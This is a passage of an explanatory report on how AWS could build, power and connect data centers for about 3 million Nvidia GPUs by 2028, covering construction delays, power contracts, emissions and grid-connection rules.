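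Construction of the North Carolina campus began in fall 2025, and its first buildings could open between early 2027 and early 2028. Construction at Wheatfield began in November 2026, and its first buildings could open between March 2028 and February 2029, which may be too late for most of the GPU plan.

AWS also has to build in many places at once. The schedule worked out earlier requires about six buildings a month like those at New Carlisle, with about 78 in 2027 and 68 in 2028. AWS opened 11 buildings at New Carlisle in the 16 months after June 2025, so it would need about nine sites working at that pace just for these GPUs.

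The GPUs alone need 5.1 GW in 2027, about 30% more than the 3.9 GW AWS added across its whole business in 2025. That would be a big increase, but not an unrealistic one. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AWS was building data centers faster than ever.

However, construction could run late, as the Mississippi campuses show. AWS expected to complete both by 2027, but Epoch AI now projects March 2028 for Canton and September 2028 for Ridgeland. If the buildings for the 2028 GPUs were all six months late, about 2.2 GW, enough for roughly 560,000 Rubin GPUs, would be delayed until 2029.

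Sometimes a data center is finished before its chips are ready. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found in September 2025 that three AWS campuses with more than 1.3 GW of IT capacity looked complete from above but were probably earning very little, partly because of problems assembling Trainium systems. A year later, AWS had the opposite problem and was storing Nvidia racks in warehouses until power was available.

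### Equipment and workers

A finished data center can't run without a substation, where transformers lower the voltage from the transmission line, and switchgear, the switches and breakers that direct the power and cut it off in a fault. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in recent years US buyers have often waited two years or more for them. With a two-year wait, AWS would have to order transformers by the end of 2026 to receive them by the end of 2028. Large buyers can order ahead for several sites, but AWS does not appear to have published its stocks or waiting times. Gas turbines matter only where a site needs a new power plant.

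In North Carolina, Amazon's buildings are ready before the substation and transmission line that will connect the campus to the grid. Until those are built, the utility Duke Energy has agreed to run 57 diesel generators on Amazon's land for less than a year. The generators let AWS start earlier, but they need their own air permit, which environmental groups oppose.

AWS is competing with other data-center builders for equipment and workers. Synergy Research Group counts more than 700 planned US data centers with 45 GW of new capacity, Haranas reported. The New Carlisle campus alone needed about 9,000 construction workers at its peak, according to WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject*. The GPU plan equals almost five of these campuses. If construction peaked at all of them at once, AWS could need more than 40,000 workers, many of them electricians and pipefitters.

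Amazon is trying to widen its supply chain and train more staff. Wiwynn, which makes server racks for Amazon, is expanding a plant in Texas and expects to add nearly 1,000 jobs by the end of 2027, according to Amazon (2026). The expansion should help more with Amazon's own hardware than with Nvidia's racks. AWS had hired nearly 1,000 people at New Carlisle by June 2026, when its first group of local trainees graduated (Inside INdiana Business, *AWS graduates first New Carlisle workforce cohort, reports nearly 1,000 hires*).

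### Local opposition and permits

AWS dropped two data-center projects within about ten weeks in 2026. In August it gave up plans for three data centers on the grounds of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland after months of local opposition (WCBM, *Amazon abandons Calvert County data centers after community pushes back*, 2026). In October it abandoned a $427 million plan for a George Washington University campus in Ashburn, Virginia (Hong, *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan*, 2026). It had intended to build four data centers there. AWS will instead donate 25 acres worth $65 million to the county and give $5 million for housing (Potomac Local News, *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn*, 2026).

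If all seven buildings had been as large as those at New Carlisle, AWS would have lost about 400 MW of planned IT power, or 4 percent of what the GPUs need. AWS can replace that capacity elsewhere, but it would have to start again with land, permits and a grid connection. Other projects have stalled but not been cancelled. GlobeSt reported in January 2026 that the planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, had put off a decision on an AWS data center because of "unanswered questions".

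Permits have also slowed work at New Carlisle. Indiana's environmental regulator ordered a temporary halt in 2025 over unauthorized damage to wetlands, according to Construction Review Online. In January 2025, AWS applied for a permit to fill wetlands and alter streams for another campus there. It changed the plan after a public hearing and applied again. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Public Notice* (2026) set a June 2026 comment deadline for the new version, 17 months after the first application. The plan would permanently fill almost five acres of wetland, and AWS has offered to create about ten acres to replace them.

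The backup generators have caused smaller problems. In June 2026, the regulator found that AWS had installed two 1,600 kW generators where its permit allowed 1,500 kW, and had run equipment before filing the required paperwork (WVPE, 2026). The regulator took no legal action. Amazon blamed an administrative error and said it had corrected its procedures. By September, it had applied to add two generators and modify others, according to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026).

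The dispute in North Carolina could cause a longer delay. The Southern Environmental Law Center and nearly 40 other groups want the state to treat Duke's temporary generators and Amazon's permanent ones as a single large source of pollution, which would require a slower, stricter review. Amazon, Duke and the state regulator reject that approach, and the state has already issued separate draft permits. Rives and Bennett reported that the case could end up in court.

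State governments could have a larger effect than any single county. Rives and Bennett also reported that Texas had followed New York in halting data center construction in July 2026, but did not say how many projects were affected. The table lists no campuses in either state, but a halt in Indiana or Louisiana would affect several gigawatts of AWS's plans.

Amazon responded to the backlash in October 2026 by promising more than $1 billion over five years for education, job training, water projects and other needs in the places where it runs data centers, according to ABC News' *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (2026). Some places still welcome the projects. Jasper County's commissioners unanimously approved the Wheatfield project in June, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Jasper County approves $7B Amazon Web Services data center project*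 (2026), and AWS broke ground there five months later.

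## Where will the electricity come from?

AWS will probably run most of the 3 million GPUs on ordinary grid power, much of it from plants that already exist. By the end of 2028, Amazon should be getting roughly 2 to 4 GW from the nuclear and gas supplies it has arranged, but the GPUs need 10.3 GW. Amazon has also backed 42 GW of carbon-free projects worldwide, mostly wind and solar farms, but it already uses that portfolio to match the electricity its existing operations consume.

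### Has Amazon set aside power for the GPUs?

Amazon does not appear to have tied any power plant or contract to the GPU plan. Its 2025 sustainability report totals carbon-free energy projects across the whole company, including solar panels on its warehouses. Amazon has named power supplies for some campuses, such as those in northern Indiana and West Texas, but has not said whether Nvidia GPUs will go there. Any new supply also has to serve Trainium chips and ordinary cloud services.

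AWS can run a data center without a special contract by buying electricity from the local utility, which draws on all the plants connected to its grid. Amazon ran all its data centers on grid power until 2026, according to *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas writes for Cleanview, a company that tracks power plants and data centers. Even the New Carlisle campus needed no new power plants, according to Cleanview's *Amazon's Power Playbook* (2026). But each campus of that size uses up some of a region's spare capacity, so AWS will find it harder to repeat this.

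### What different contracts add

Some contracts lead to new power plants. If Amazon agrees to pay for a gas plant or to buy a solar farm's output for 15 or 20 years, the developer can borrow the money to build it. Supply rises along with demand, but only once the plant opens.

Buying the output of an existing plant adds no electricity at first, because the plant was already running and its previous customers must now get their power elsewhere. The contract can still help later if it keeps open a plant that would otherwise have closed.

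Under annual matching, a company reports a 100 percent match if its wind and solar projects produced at least as much electricity over the year as it used. These projects can add to the supply if they are new plants. But they often produce power at different times from when the company uses it, so the grid covers the shortfall hour by hour.

### The main contracts and their total by the end of 2028

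| Supply | Type and place | Full size | Start | New plant? | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talen, Susquehanna | Nuclear, Pennsylvania | 1.9 GW by 2032 | Already supplying | No | About 1.2 GW |
| Constellation, Calvert Cliffs | Nuclear, Maryland | 0.7 GW | Not announced | 0.2 GW of new capacity, 2030–2032 | 0 to 0.5 GW |
| NIPSCO | Gas and a battery, Indiana | 2.4 GW by 2032 | January 2027 | Yes, plus power from the market | About 0.8 GW |
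| Entergy | Gas, Mississippi | 2.25 GW, three plants | First plant in 2028 | Yes, but it replaces an older one | 0 to 0.75 GW |
| GW Ranch | On-site gas, Texas | 5 GW | 2028 | Yes | 0.2 to 1 GW |
| Homer City | Gas, Pennsylvania | 4.4 to 4.5 GW | No supply contract announced | Yes | Not counted |
| X-energy | Small reactors, Washington and Indiana | About 1 GW each | After 2028 | Yes | None |
| Nevada projects | Geothermal, solar and batteries | 0.7 GW | Not announced | Yes | Not counted |
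| **Total** | | | | | **2.2 to 4.3 GW** |

These contracts would cover at most about two-fifths of the power the GPUs need. If AWS grows as estimated earlier, its whole business could add about 25 GW from 2026 to 2028, and the contracts would cover between a tenth and a sixth of that.

The total could be somewhat higher. Cleanview counted 3.12 GW of nuclear power that Amazon had bought by September 2026, before it announced the Calvert Cliffs deal. The Talen contract accounts for 1.92 GW of that. If the other 1.2 GW also comes from an existing plant and reaches Amazon by 2028, the top of the range rises to about 5.5 GW.

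The table leaves out most of Amazon's wind and solar projects because their output depends on the weather and can't be added to the output of plants that can run at any hour.

### Plants that utilities are building

Amazon's largest arrangement with a utility is in northern Indiana. Utility Dive reported that GenCo, an affiliate of the Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), plans to build two 1.3 GW gas plants and a 400 MW battery to serve Amazon's data centers. The work, including new transmission lines, will cost about $7 billion. NIPSCO expects its customers other than data centers to need about 2.3 GW in 2028, so Amazon's sites would eventually use more than all of them combined.

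Amazon will fund the plants, the battery and the lines, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Indiana utility to deliver 1.6GWh BESS for Amazon's data center expansion*. NIPSCO intends to start with simple gas turbines and later convert them to combined-cycle plants, which get more electricity from the same gas by using the hot exhaust to make steam.

GenCo will start supplying Amazon on 1 January 2027 and reach 2.4 GW by the end of 2032, according to Particle.news' *NIPSCO Details $7 Billion Buildout to Power Amazon Data Centers in Indiana*. If supply grows steadily, Amazon will have about 0.8 GW by the end of 2028. It may have more by then, because Reuters' *NiSource signs long-term power deal with Alphabet, expands Amazon agreement* (2026) reported in April that NIPSCO's parent company had expanded the agreement to deliver power sooner. Amazon also has a one-time option, open until March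 2029, to cut the contract in half, to 1.2 GW.

Much of the early power will probably come from existing plants. GenCo plans to use power from the market as well as its own plants, and it is unlikely to finish two large gas plants in time for the first deliveries. If deliveries increase at a steady pace under the current schedule, only a third of the 2.4 GW of data centers that Amazon has announced for northern Indiana would have power by the end of 2028.

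In Mississippi, the utility Entergy is adding gas plants that will serve Amazon and other customers. Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark* lists three plants of roughly 750 MW each, called Delta Blues, Vicksburg and Traceview. Delta Blues should open in 2028, according to Press Register's *Entergy Mississippi breaks ground*, but Entergy will then retire the 50-year-old Gerald Andrus plant, so the state's net gain from Delta Blues will be less than 750 MW.

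Entergy says, plausibly, that Amazon's business lets it replace units more than 50 years old sooner, and that the new plants will use less fuel. But AWS's campuses at Canton and Ridgeland should together need about 1.7 GW by September 2028, and Delta Blues could supply less than half of that even if all its output went to AWS. The rest would have to come from Entergy's other plants or from neighboring utilities.

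### Nuclear power

Talen Energy owns most of Susquehanna, a 2.5 GW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 2024 it sold AWS an adjacent data-center campus that was designed for up to 960 MW and wired directly to the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. That November, federal regulators rejected a change that would have let the plant send more power straight to the data center.

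Talen and Amazon avoided the problem in June 2025 by moving the arrangement onto the grid. Talen now sells Amazon the power as a retail supplier. The plant feeds the transmission network, and AWS's data centers draw from the network like any other customer. The new arrangement did not need approval from the federal regulator, according to Utility Dive. Talen expected to switch over an existing 300 MW supply in spring 2026, after transmission upgrades. The rules for siting a data center beside a power plant were still being worked out.

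The new 17-year, $18 billion contract covers up to 1,920 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. The power travels over the grid, so Amazon can use it at other sites in Pennsylvania as well as at the campus next to the plant. Deliveries should reach 1,200 MW by 2029 and, according to E&E News' *Amazon and Talen Energy expand nuclear power supply deal*, the full 1,920 MW in 2032.

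At that point Amazon would be buying about 77 percent of the plant's capacity. Amazon would have a steady supply of electricity generated without emitting carbon dioxide, but the region would have up to 1.9 GW of new demand and no new power plant to meet it.

Amazon signed a similar contract with Constellation, the owner of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, about two months after Amazon gave up its plan to build data centers there. Amazon will buy 690 MW for 20 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). Constellation will use the deal to add 190 MW to the plant between 2030 and 2032, too late for the GPU plan. If the 690 MW includes those 190 MW, Amazon could get at most 500 MW before the expansion.

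The larger benefit may come later, when the licenses for Calvert Cliffs' two reactors expire in 2034 and 2036. Constellation says Amazon's commitment will help it renew them for another 20 years. Amazon argues that its nuclear contracts in general make owners less likely to close plants when market prices fall, because the contracts guarantee a price. This is a fair point, but nobody can say for certain whether Constellation would have sought renewal without the contract, because nuclear plants are worth much more now that data centers are competing for their power.

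Amazon is also paying for new reactors. It has invested in X-energy, which designs small modular reactors, which are small enough for factories to make many of their parts. The two companies aim to add more than 5 GW to the US grid by 2039. In October, *Amazon Funds Nuclear Project Planned to Generate Nearly 1 Gigawatt* (D'Attaray, 2026) described the companies' first project, the Cascade facility in Washington State.

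In the same month, Amazon, X-energy and the utility American Electric Power agreed to explore a 960 MW plant at a former coal site in Indiana. If the companies go ahead, Amazon would buy the power under a long-term contract covering the plant's full cost (Walton, 2026, *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*). None of these reactors will help with the GPU plan, because the GPUs AWS is installing now will have been out of use for years by 2039 if they last the five to six years Amazon expects.

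### Gas plants beside the data center

In August 2026, Amazon confirmed that it had acquired GW Ranch, a site in Pecos County, West Texas, and would buy power there from a private gas plant. The campus will not be connected to the Texas grid at first, so AWS can open it without waiting for a connection, but the plant will have to meet all of the campus's demand.

The plant's air permit lists 35 turbines with a combined capacity of up to 7.65 GW, but Thomas notes that it also gives a nominal output of 5 GW. Spare turbines probably explain much of the gap, because an off-grid site can't draw on other power plants when a turbine breaks down or needs maintenance. The 5 GW figure is the better one to compare with the load. It would run about 1.27 million Rubin GPUs at full power.

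The developer, Pacifico Energy, planned to deliver 1 GW in 2028 and 5 GW in 2030, according to BIC Magazine's *Pacifico Energy announces GW Ranch project*. Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon's *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*, a campaign page, gives 2027 for the first gigawatt and 2031 for the fifth. AWS's building record fits the developer's 2028 date better. Satellite images showed land clearing at the site in July 2026, and AWS has opened its first buildings elsewhere 16 to 27 months after that stage. At that pace, the first buildings here would open between November 2027 and October 2028.

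So far, though, Amazon has filed construction permits for only three buildings there. If they are like those at New Carlisle, together they will use about 0.2 GW. AWS would need 14 or 15 buildings to use the first gigawatt, so it has to start many more soon if it wants all that power in 2028.

Amazon may do something similar at Homer City, in western Pennsylvania, where a developer is building a 4.4 to 4.5 GW gas plant on the site of a coal plant that closed in 2023. Amazon has applied to build 36 data centers on about 1,100 acres there, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Amazon Files Plans for 36 Data Centers at Homer City Gas Plant* (2026). Thirty-six buildings like those at New Carlisle would use 2.3 to 2.6 GW, a little over half of what the plant could produce.

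Work on the power plant is well ahead of work on the data centers, though opponents are still challenging the plant's air permit. By late October the builders had set the first of seven large turbines on its foundation, and more than 2,000 people were working at the site, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Homer City Update* (2026). The county's review of Amazon's plan should end on 12 January 2027, according to Concerned Residents of Western PA's *Homer City Data Center Project Community Fact Sheet* (2026). If AWS got approval and cleared land immediately, its first buildings could open between May 2028 and April 2029.

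Cleanview counts eight gas plants, totaling 17.5 GW, that developers and utilities are building to serve Amazon. GW Ranch, Homer City, the two NIPSCO plants and the three Entergy plants come to about 17 GW if GW Ranch is counted at 7.65 GW rather than 5 GW, so Cleanview probably used the larger figure. The total also seems to include Homer City, where Amazon has not announced a power contract, and plants in Mississippi that will also serve other customers. It gives a good idea of how much gas capacity is connected with Amazon's growth, but Amazon will not get all of that capacity.

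### Wind, solar and batteries

Amazon's carbon-free portfolio is much larger than its gas and nuclear contracts. As of January 2026, it included 712 projects in 30 countries with a total capacity of 42 GW, including 25.6 GW in the United States. Almost all of the 42 GW is in 264 large solar projects, 109 wind projects and two nuclear projects. The other 337 projects are rooftop solar installations with a combined capacity of only 42 MW.

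Some of these projects are still under construction. Amazon puts the portfolio's output at 131 TWh a year, and says the portfolio could power 13 million US homes once it is complete. That works out to about 10,000 kilowatt-hours per home, so the 131 TWh almost certainly describes the finished portfolio too. This output averages 15 GW over the year, or 36 percent of the 42 GW.

A 1 GW solar farm would produce less electricity over a year than a 1 GW data center would use. A typical large US solar farm averages about 25 percent of its rated output over a year because of night, clouds and low winter sun, so 1 GW of panels would average 0.25 GW and produce 2.2 TWh a year. A data center drawing a full gigawatt all year would use 8.76 TWh, four times as much. If the data center averaged 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, the panels would produce between 31 and 42 percent as much electricity as it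 used.

Amazon would need 4 GW of panels to match the full gigawatt over the year. On an average day they would produce 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh), as much as the data center uses. If they produced all of it in ten hours of daylight, the data center could use only 10 GWh in that time, and the other 14 GWh would go to other customers. For the remaining 14 hours, the data center would draw from the grid. Amazon could report that it had matched 100 percent of its electricity, though the panels had supplied only 42 percent of it at the time it was used.

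Batteries can move some of the surplus into the night. The one NIPSCO plans for Amazon could deliver 400 MW for four hours, or 1.6 GWh. Nine of these would carry the data center through those 14 hours, ignoring losses, but getting through several cloudy winter days would take far more. At the end of 2025, Amazon had 15 solar projects with batteries attached, with a combined capacity of 2.3 GW. In September 2026, it announced another 700 MW in Nevada, a mix of geothermal power and solar with batteries (Hart, 2026, *Nevada AI Data Centers Get 700MW Amazon Renewable Power*). Geothermal plants use heat from underground and can run day and night, so they suit a data center better than solar alone.

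Once all 3 million GPUs are running, they should use 54 to 72 TWh a year, equal to 41 to 55 percent of the output of Amazon's whole portfolio. To match that use, Amazon would need another 17 to 23 GW of projects with the same average output per gigawatt. It announced about 8 GW of new projects in 2025, so at that pace it would need two to three years of new contracts. Projects still under construction would help, but Amazon also needs to match the electricity used by the rest of AWS's growth.

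### Amazon's emissions

Amazon reported emissions of 80.85 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2025, 16 percent more than in 2024. The unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The total is slightly more than New Zealand emits, according to GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom* (2026). Amazon also said it had matched all of its electricity with renewable energy for the third year in a row.

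Emissions from purchased electricity rose 34 percent to 3.74 million metric tons, about 5 percent of the total. The figure is small partly because Amazon uses market-based accounting, which gives a company credit for the clean power it has bought. Location-based accounting instead uses the average emissions of the grids where the company's buildings are, regardless of its contracts. It would normally give a much higher number for a company that buys as much wind and solar power as Amazon.

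Construction and equipment had a larger effect on Amazon's reported emissions. Emissions from capital goods, which include buildings and servers, rose by 43 percent in 2025 to 16.96 million metric tons, accounting for nearly half of the company's total increase. The GPU plan will add to this category even if Amazon matches every kilowatt-hour the chips use.

Amazon says it will report what share of the energy powering its operations is carbon-free. It has not said whether it will calculate that share hour by hour.

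### The argument over new gas plants

Environmental groups argue that data centers lead to new gas plants, even if their owners buy clean power. This fits how grids work. Operators generally run the plants with the lowest running costs first. Wind, solar and nuclear plants are cheap to run, so they already produce nearly all they can, and gas plants usually cover any extra demand. When existing plants can't keep up, utilities often build gas plants because they can run at any hour.

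There is plenty of evidence for this where AWS is building. Besides the plants in Mississippi, Entergy plans 5.2 GW of new gas plants for a Meta campus in Louisiana, according to S&P Global. S&P Global also expects 173 planned data centers to add 9.6 GW of demand across the Southeast.

Environmentalists say the new gas turbines in Indiana could emit four times as much carbon as an old coal plant did in its latest year, according to Energy Central's *NIPSCO to supply 3 GW to Amazon data centers in northern Indiana*. That comparison may overstate the change, since old coal plants often run for only part of the year, but it still shows that the gas plants would more than replace the coal plant's output.

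GW Ranch, the most extreme case, has a permit to emit up to 33 million US tons (about 30 million metric tons) of greenhouse gases a year. The country's highest-emitting coal plant released just over 20 million US tons of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*.

Power plants rarely emit all that their permits allow. If the permitted 33 million tons assumes all 7.65 GW running around the clock, the plant would emit 0.45 metric tons per megawatt-hour. At a steady 5 GW, it would emit about 20 million metric tons a year, equal to a quarter of Amazon's total emissions in 2025. Gas plants with the same emissions rate would emit 24 to 32 million metric tons a year if they supplied all 3 million GPUs.

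Luke Metzger, who runs the group Environment Texas, told Webb that data centers with their own gas plants would miss out on the grid's growing supply of wind, solar and batteries. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because if AWS put 5 GW of new load on the Texas grid, gas plants would supply much of it too, at least until developers built more wind and solar farms. But a data center on the grid gets cleaner power as the grid improves, while one with its own gas plant does so only if the owner changes the plant.

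According to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres* (2026), Amazon replied that it still intends to reach net-zero emissions by 2040 and has supported 40 carbon-free projects in Texas, with a combined capacity of nearly 10 GW. It added that new on-site generation would not raise electricity costs for Texas families, but this doesn't address the plant's emissions. The 10 GW only partly answers the critics. The projects together probably produce 3 to 4 GW on average, less than GW Ranch is designed to deliver, and Amazon told Cleanview that they power its existing data centers.

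Amazon also said it was "exploring opportunities" for solar panels and batteries at GW Ranch. Pacifico has planned up to 750 MW of solar there. That would average about 0.19 GW, or 4 percent of the 5 GW, so almost all of the campus's electricity would still come from gas.

Gas plants often run for 30 years or more, so one that Pacifico finishes in 2030 would still be fairly new in 2040, when Amazon has promised to reach net zero. Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon argues that most of the pollution would come from unbuilt parts of GW Ranch, so Amazon still has time to choose something else. Amazon says it designed the campus to move to grid power when a connection becomes available, but it has not given a date.

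## How does a site this large get connected to the grid?

AWS applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines can carry the load. The utility then signs an agreement with AWS, builds whatever is missing and supplies power in stages. This can take little more than a year where the grid has room, and up to seven years in the most crowded areas. AWS can sometimes shorten the wait by building beside a power plant, adding new generation or accepting cuts in supply when the grid is under stress. Regulators are still writing many of the rules for these shortcuts.

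### From application to full power

A data center usually buys electricity at retail, so AWS deals mainly with the utility. AWS tells the utility where the site is, how many megawatts it needs and when. The utility then arranges transmission service for AWS.

In much of the country, a regional operator coordinates the grid. The largest, PJM Interconnection, covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio, Pennsylvania and part of Indiana. PJM's member utilities run most of the studies for new loads under their own procedures. PJM checks that the resulting local projects won't harm the wider grid, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales.

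For the study, engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network and test it at times of high demand, with some equipment out of service. If a line would overload or the voltage would fall too low, they look for an upgrade that fixes it. They also simulate the first seconds after a fault, because data centers can switch to their backup supply almost instantly when the voltage dips. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centers in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid this way after a fault on a power line, leaving operators to manage a sudden surplus of power, according to the reliability organization NERC.

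The study produces a list of equipment, an estimated cost and a construction time. To go ahead, AWS signs an agreement and usually pays a deposit or provides a financial guarantee. The study fees are small. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 application fee and takes a $100,000 deposit, plus $200,000 if the site needs a detailed electrical simulation. These charges total about 6 percent of the price of one $5 million GPU rack, so they won't deter a large developer from applying in several places at once.

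Construction usually takes much longer than the study. The site needs its own substation, and the utility may have to build new transmission lines or replace equipment many miles away. Long waits for transformers can add to the delay.

AWS doesn't need all the power on the first day, so the utility can supply what the existing lines will carry and add more as it finishes the upgrades. In northern Indiana, for example, AWS's supply will grow over six years.

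### How long are the waits?

Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, has some of the longest waits for a grid connection. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that the local utility, Dominion Energy, was telling developers of sites above 100 MW that they could wait up to seven years. A developer who applied that year might not get full power until 2031, long after the GPU plan ends.

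In central Ohio, the utility AEP Ohio stopped taking on new data centers in March 2023 because its transmission lines were nearly full. The pause lasted until state regulators approved special terms for data centers in July 2025. AES Ohio, which serves the Dayton area, told federal regulators that it expected more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak demand.

Indiana has been faster, at least at New Carlisle, where AWS opened its first buildings about 16 months after it began clearing land.

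In Texas, large customers had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for more than 200 GW by late 2025, over twice the highest demand the Texas grid had ever served. Most of the projects behind those requests will never be built. ERCOT has been moving from studying requests one by one to studying them in batches, starting with one called Batch Zero.

Speculative requests lengthen the waits everywhere. A developer may apply to several utilities for the same data center and build only where it gets power first, but each utility has to study the request as if it were real. Requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to about 13 GW after new terms required developers to commit money.

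### Amazon's dispute in Oregon

Even an agreement with a utility doesn't guarantee power on time. In October 2025, Amazon filed a complaint with Oregon's Public Utility Commission against PacifiCorp, a utility owned by Berkshire Hathaway, over four new data center campuses. Amazon said PacifiCorp had broken obligations dating back to 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Says Berkshire Utility Failing to Power Data Centers* (2025).

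Amazon said the first campus had received less power than PacifiCorp promised and the second had received none, according to Elkhorn Media Group's *Amazon files complaint with PUC* (2025). Amazon also accused PacifiCorp of refusing to complete its own standard contracting process for a third campus. Energy Central's *Amazon accuses PacifiCorp for failing to power up Oregon data centers* reports Amazon's allegation that PacifiCorp was withholding connections to "extract payments" that their agreements did not require.

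Amazon could not buy from another utility because the campuses are in PacifiCorp's exclusive service territory, so it asked the commission either to make PacifiCorp serve the sites or to remove them from that territory. In its *Partial Motion to Dismiss*, PacifiCorp asked the commission to throw out the second request. It filed counterclaims in December 2025.

These are Amazon's allegations, and PacifiCorp may have had good reasons for some of the delay. It was also under financial strain from wildfire lawsuits. But the case shows how vulnerable AWS can be when only one company is allowed to connect it to the grid. About four years after the earliest obligations Amazon cited, one of its campuses still had no power from PacifiCorp.

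In November 2026 the Oregon Public Utility Commission approved rules for PacifiCorp requiring future data centers to pay the cost of serving them (*PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs*, 2026). The rules may prevent some later disputes about payment, but they do not by themselves decide Amazon's complaint.

### Faster routes and their conditions

A data center beside an existing power plant can take some of its electricity directly from the plant, which may reduce the need for new transmission lines. But the plant's existing customers then need replacement power. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for these sites. An existing plant can't withdraw its capacity from the grid until the necessary upgrades, which its owner must pay for, are finished, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric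 Loads*.

PJM also has to offer three new kinds of grid service for data centers beside power plants. The first provides interruptible power until the upgrades are complete, and then ordinary service. The second guarantees power up to a fixed limit, which can be well below what the data center uses if the plant next door supplies the rest. The third provides power only when the grid has spare capacity. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that the first service should connect data centers sooner, because under the old rules they would probably have had to wait for every upgrade. FERC set the terms for all three in June 2026. By then, Talen and Amazon had moved their Susquehanna contract to ordinary grid service.

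A site supplied by new power plants doesn't take power from existing customers. In SPP, a new plant can get a faster study if it serves only one large load and is no more than two substations away from it. The Midwest's grid operator, MISO, was preparing a similar fast track in July 2026 for plants that never send power to the wider grid, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). MISO covers AWS's sites in Mississippi and much of Indiana. The fast track saves time on paperwork, but AWS would still have to wait for turbines.

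SPP also offers power to large loads before the grid is fully ready for them, provided it can cut them off. This service lasts at most seven years, by which time the customer should have enough generation and transmission for ordinary service. It may suit AWS's campuses in northwest Louisiana, since SPP covers part of that region.

| Route | Region | Main condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site beside an existing plant | PJM | The plant's capacity stays on the grid until upgrades are finished | FERC set terms in June 2026 |
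| Site beside an existing plant | Texas | State regulators must approve | Law since June 2025 |
| New plant near the site | SPP | The plant serves only that load | Approved January 2026 |
| New plant at the site | MISO | The plant sends no power to the wider grid | MISO planned to file in July 2026 |
| Interruptible power | SPP | The grid operator can cut supply; seven-year limit | Approved June 2026 |
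| No grid connection | Any, including GW Ranch in Texas | The site's own plant must meet all demand | GW Ranch due in 2028 |

### What FERC wants to change

In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large loads. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with orders to the regional grid operators. It told PJM that its rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they lacked a clear process for large loads, and ordered PJM to either defend the rules or explain how to fix them.

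FERC suggested treating any new commercial or industrial site of 50 MW or more as a large load if it connects at more than 69 kilovolts. One AWS building like those at New Carlisle, at 65 to 73 MW with cooling, would be large enough to qualify. FERC also suggested that studies take no more than 60 to 90 days, and that applicants pay a non-refundable fee, meet tougher requirements at each stage and disclose similar requests they have made for the same project.

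FERC also wants utilities to consider cheaper and quicker alternatives to new lines. For example, utilities can replace the wires on existing towers with ones that carry more current, or raise a line's limit on cool and windy days. Supporters told FERC that these technologies often take one to three years to install.

After connection, the grid operator would need live data from the site and a way to disconnect it remotely in an emergency. It might also limit how fast the load can change. SPP already limits changes to 20 MW per minute, so a 1 GW campus there would take at least 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

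PJM and four other grid operators filed their proposals in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is at least four times as long as FERC suggested. A joint study could still save time overall, because a new plant close to a new data center can make some grid upgrades unnecessary.

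FERC's 90-day target would not shorten the longest waits by much. Cutting a one-year study to 90 days would take nine months off a wait that can last seven years, and most of the rest is construction.

The new rules will probably have little effect on the GPU plan. FERC said it did not want to disrupt existing agreements, and AWS must already have arranged connections for most of the buildings it will open by 2028. The orders also don't cover areas without a regional grid operator, including PacifiCorp's part of Oregon and most of North Carolina. FERC has kept a separate proceeding open for these areas, according to the law firm White & Case.

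### Who gets cut off first in PJM?

PJM has a shortage of power plants as well as crowded lines. It expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that from data centers. In its auction for 2028–2029, it secured 6.8 GW less generating capacity than it needs to meet its reliability standard.

In August 2026, PJM proposed that, starting in June 2027, new data centers of 50 MW or more be the first to lose power in a shortage unless they brought enough new generating capacity of their own. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. FERC wrote that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", and retail service is a matter for the states (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large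 load interconnection plan*).

FERC kept only the 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads. For now, AWS's new sites in PJM don't have to accept being cut off first, but they also can't use PJM's proposed rules to earn protection from cuts by bringing new generation. PJM can file a revised plan. Its August framework for FERC's wider proceeding already included both firm and interruptible service (Bielak, 2026, *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework*).

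### Texas Senate Bill 6

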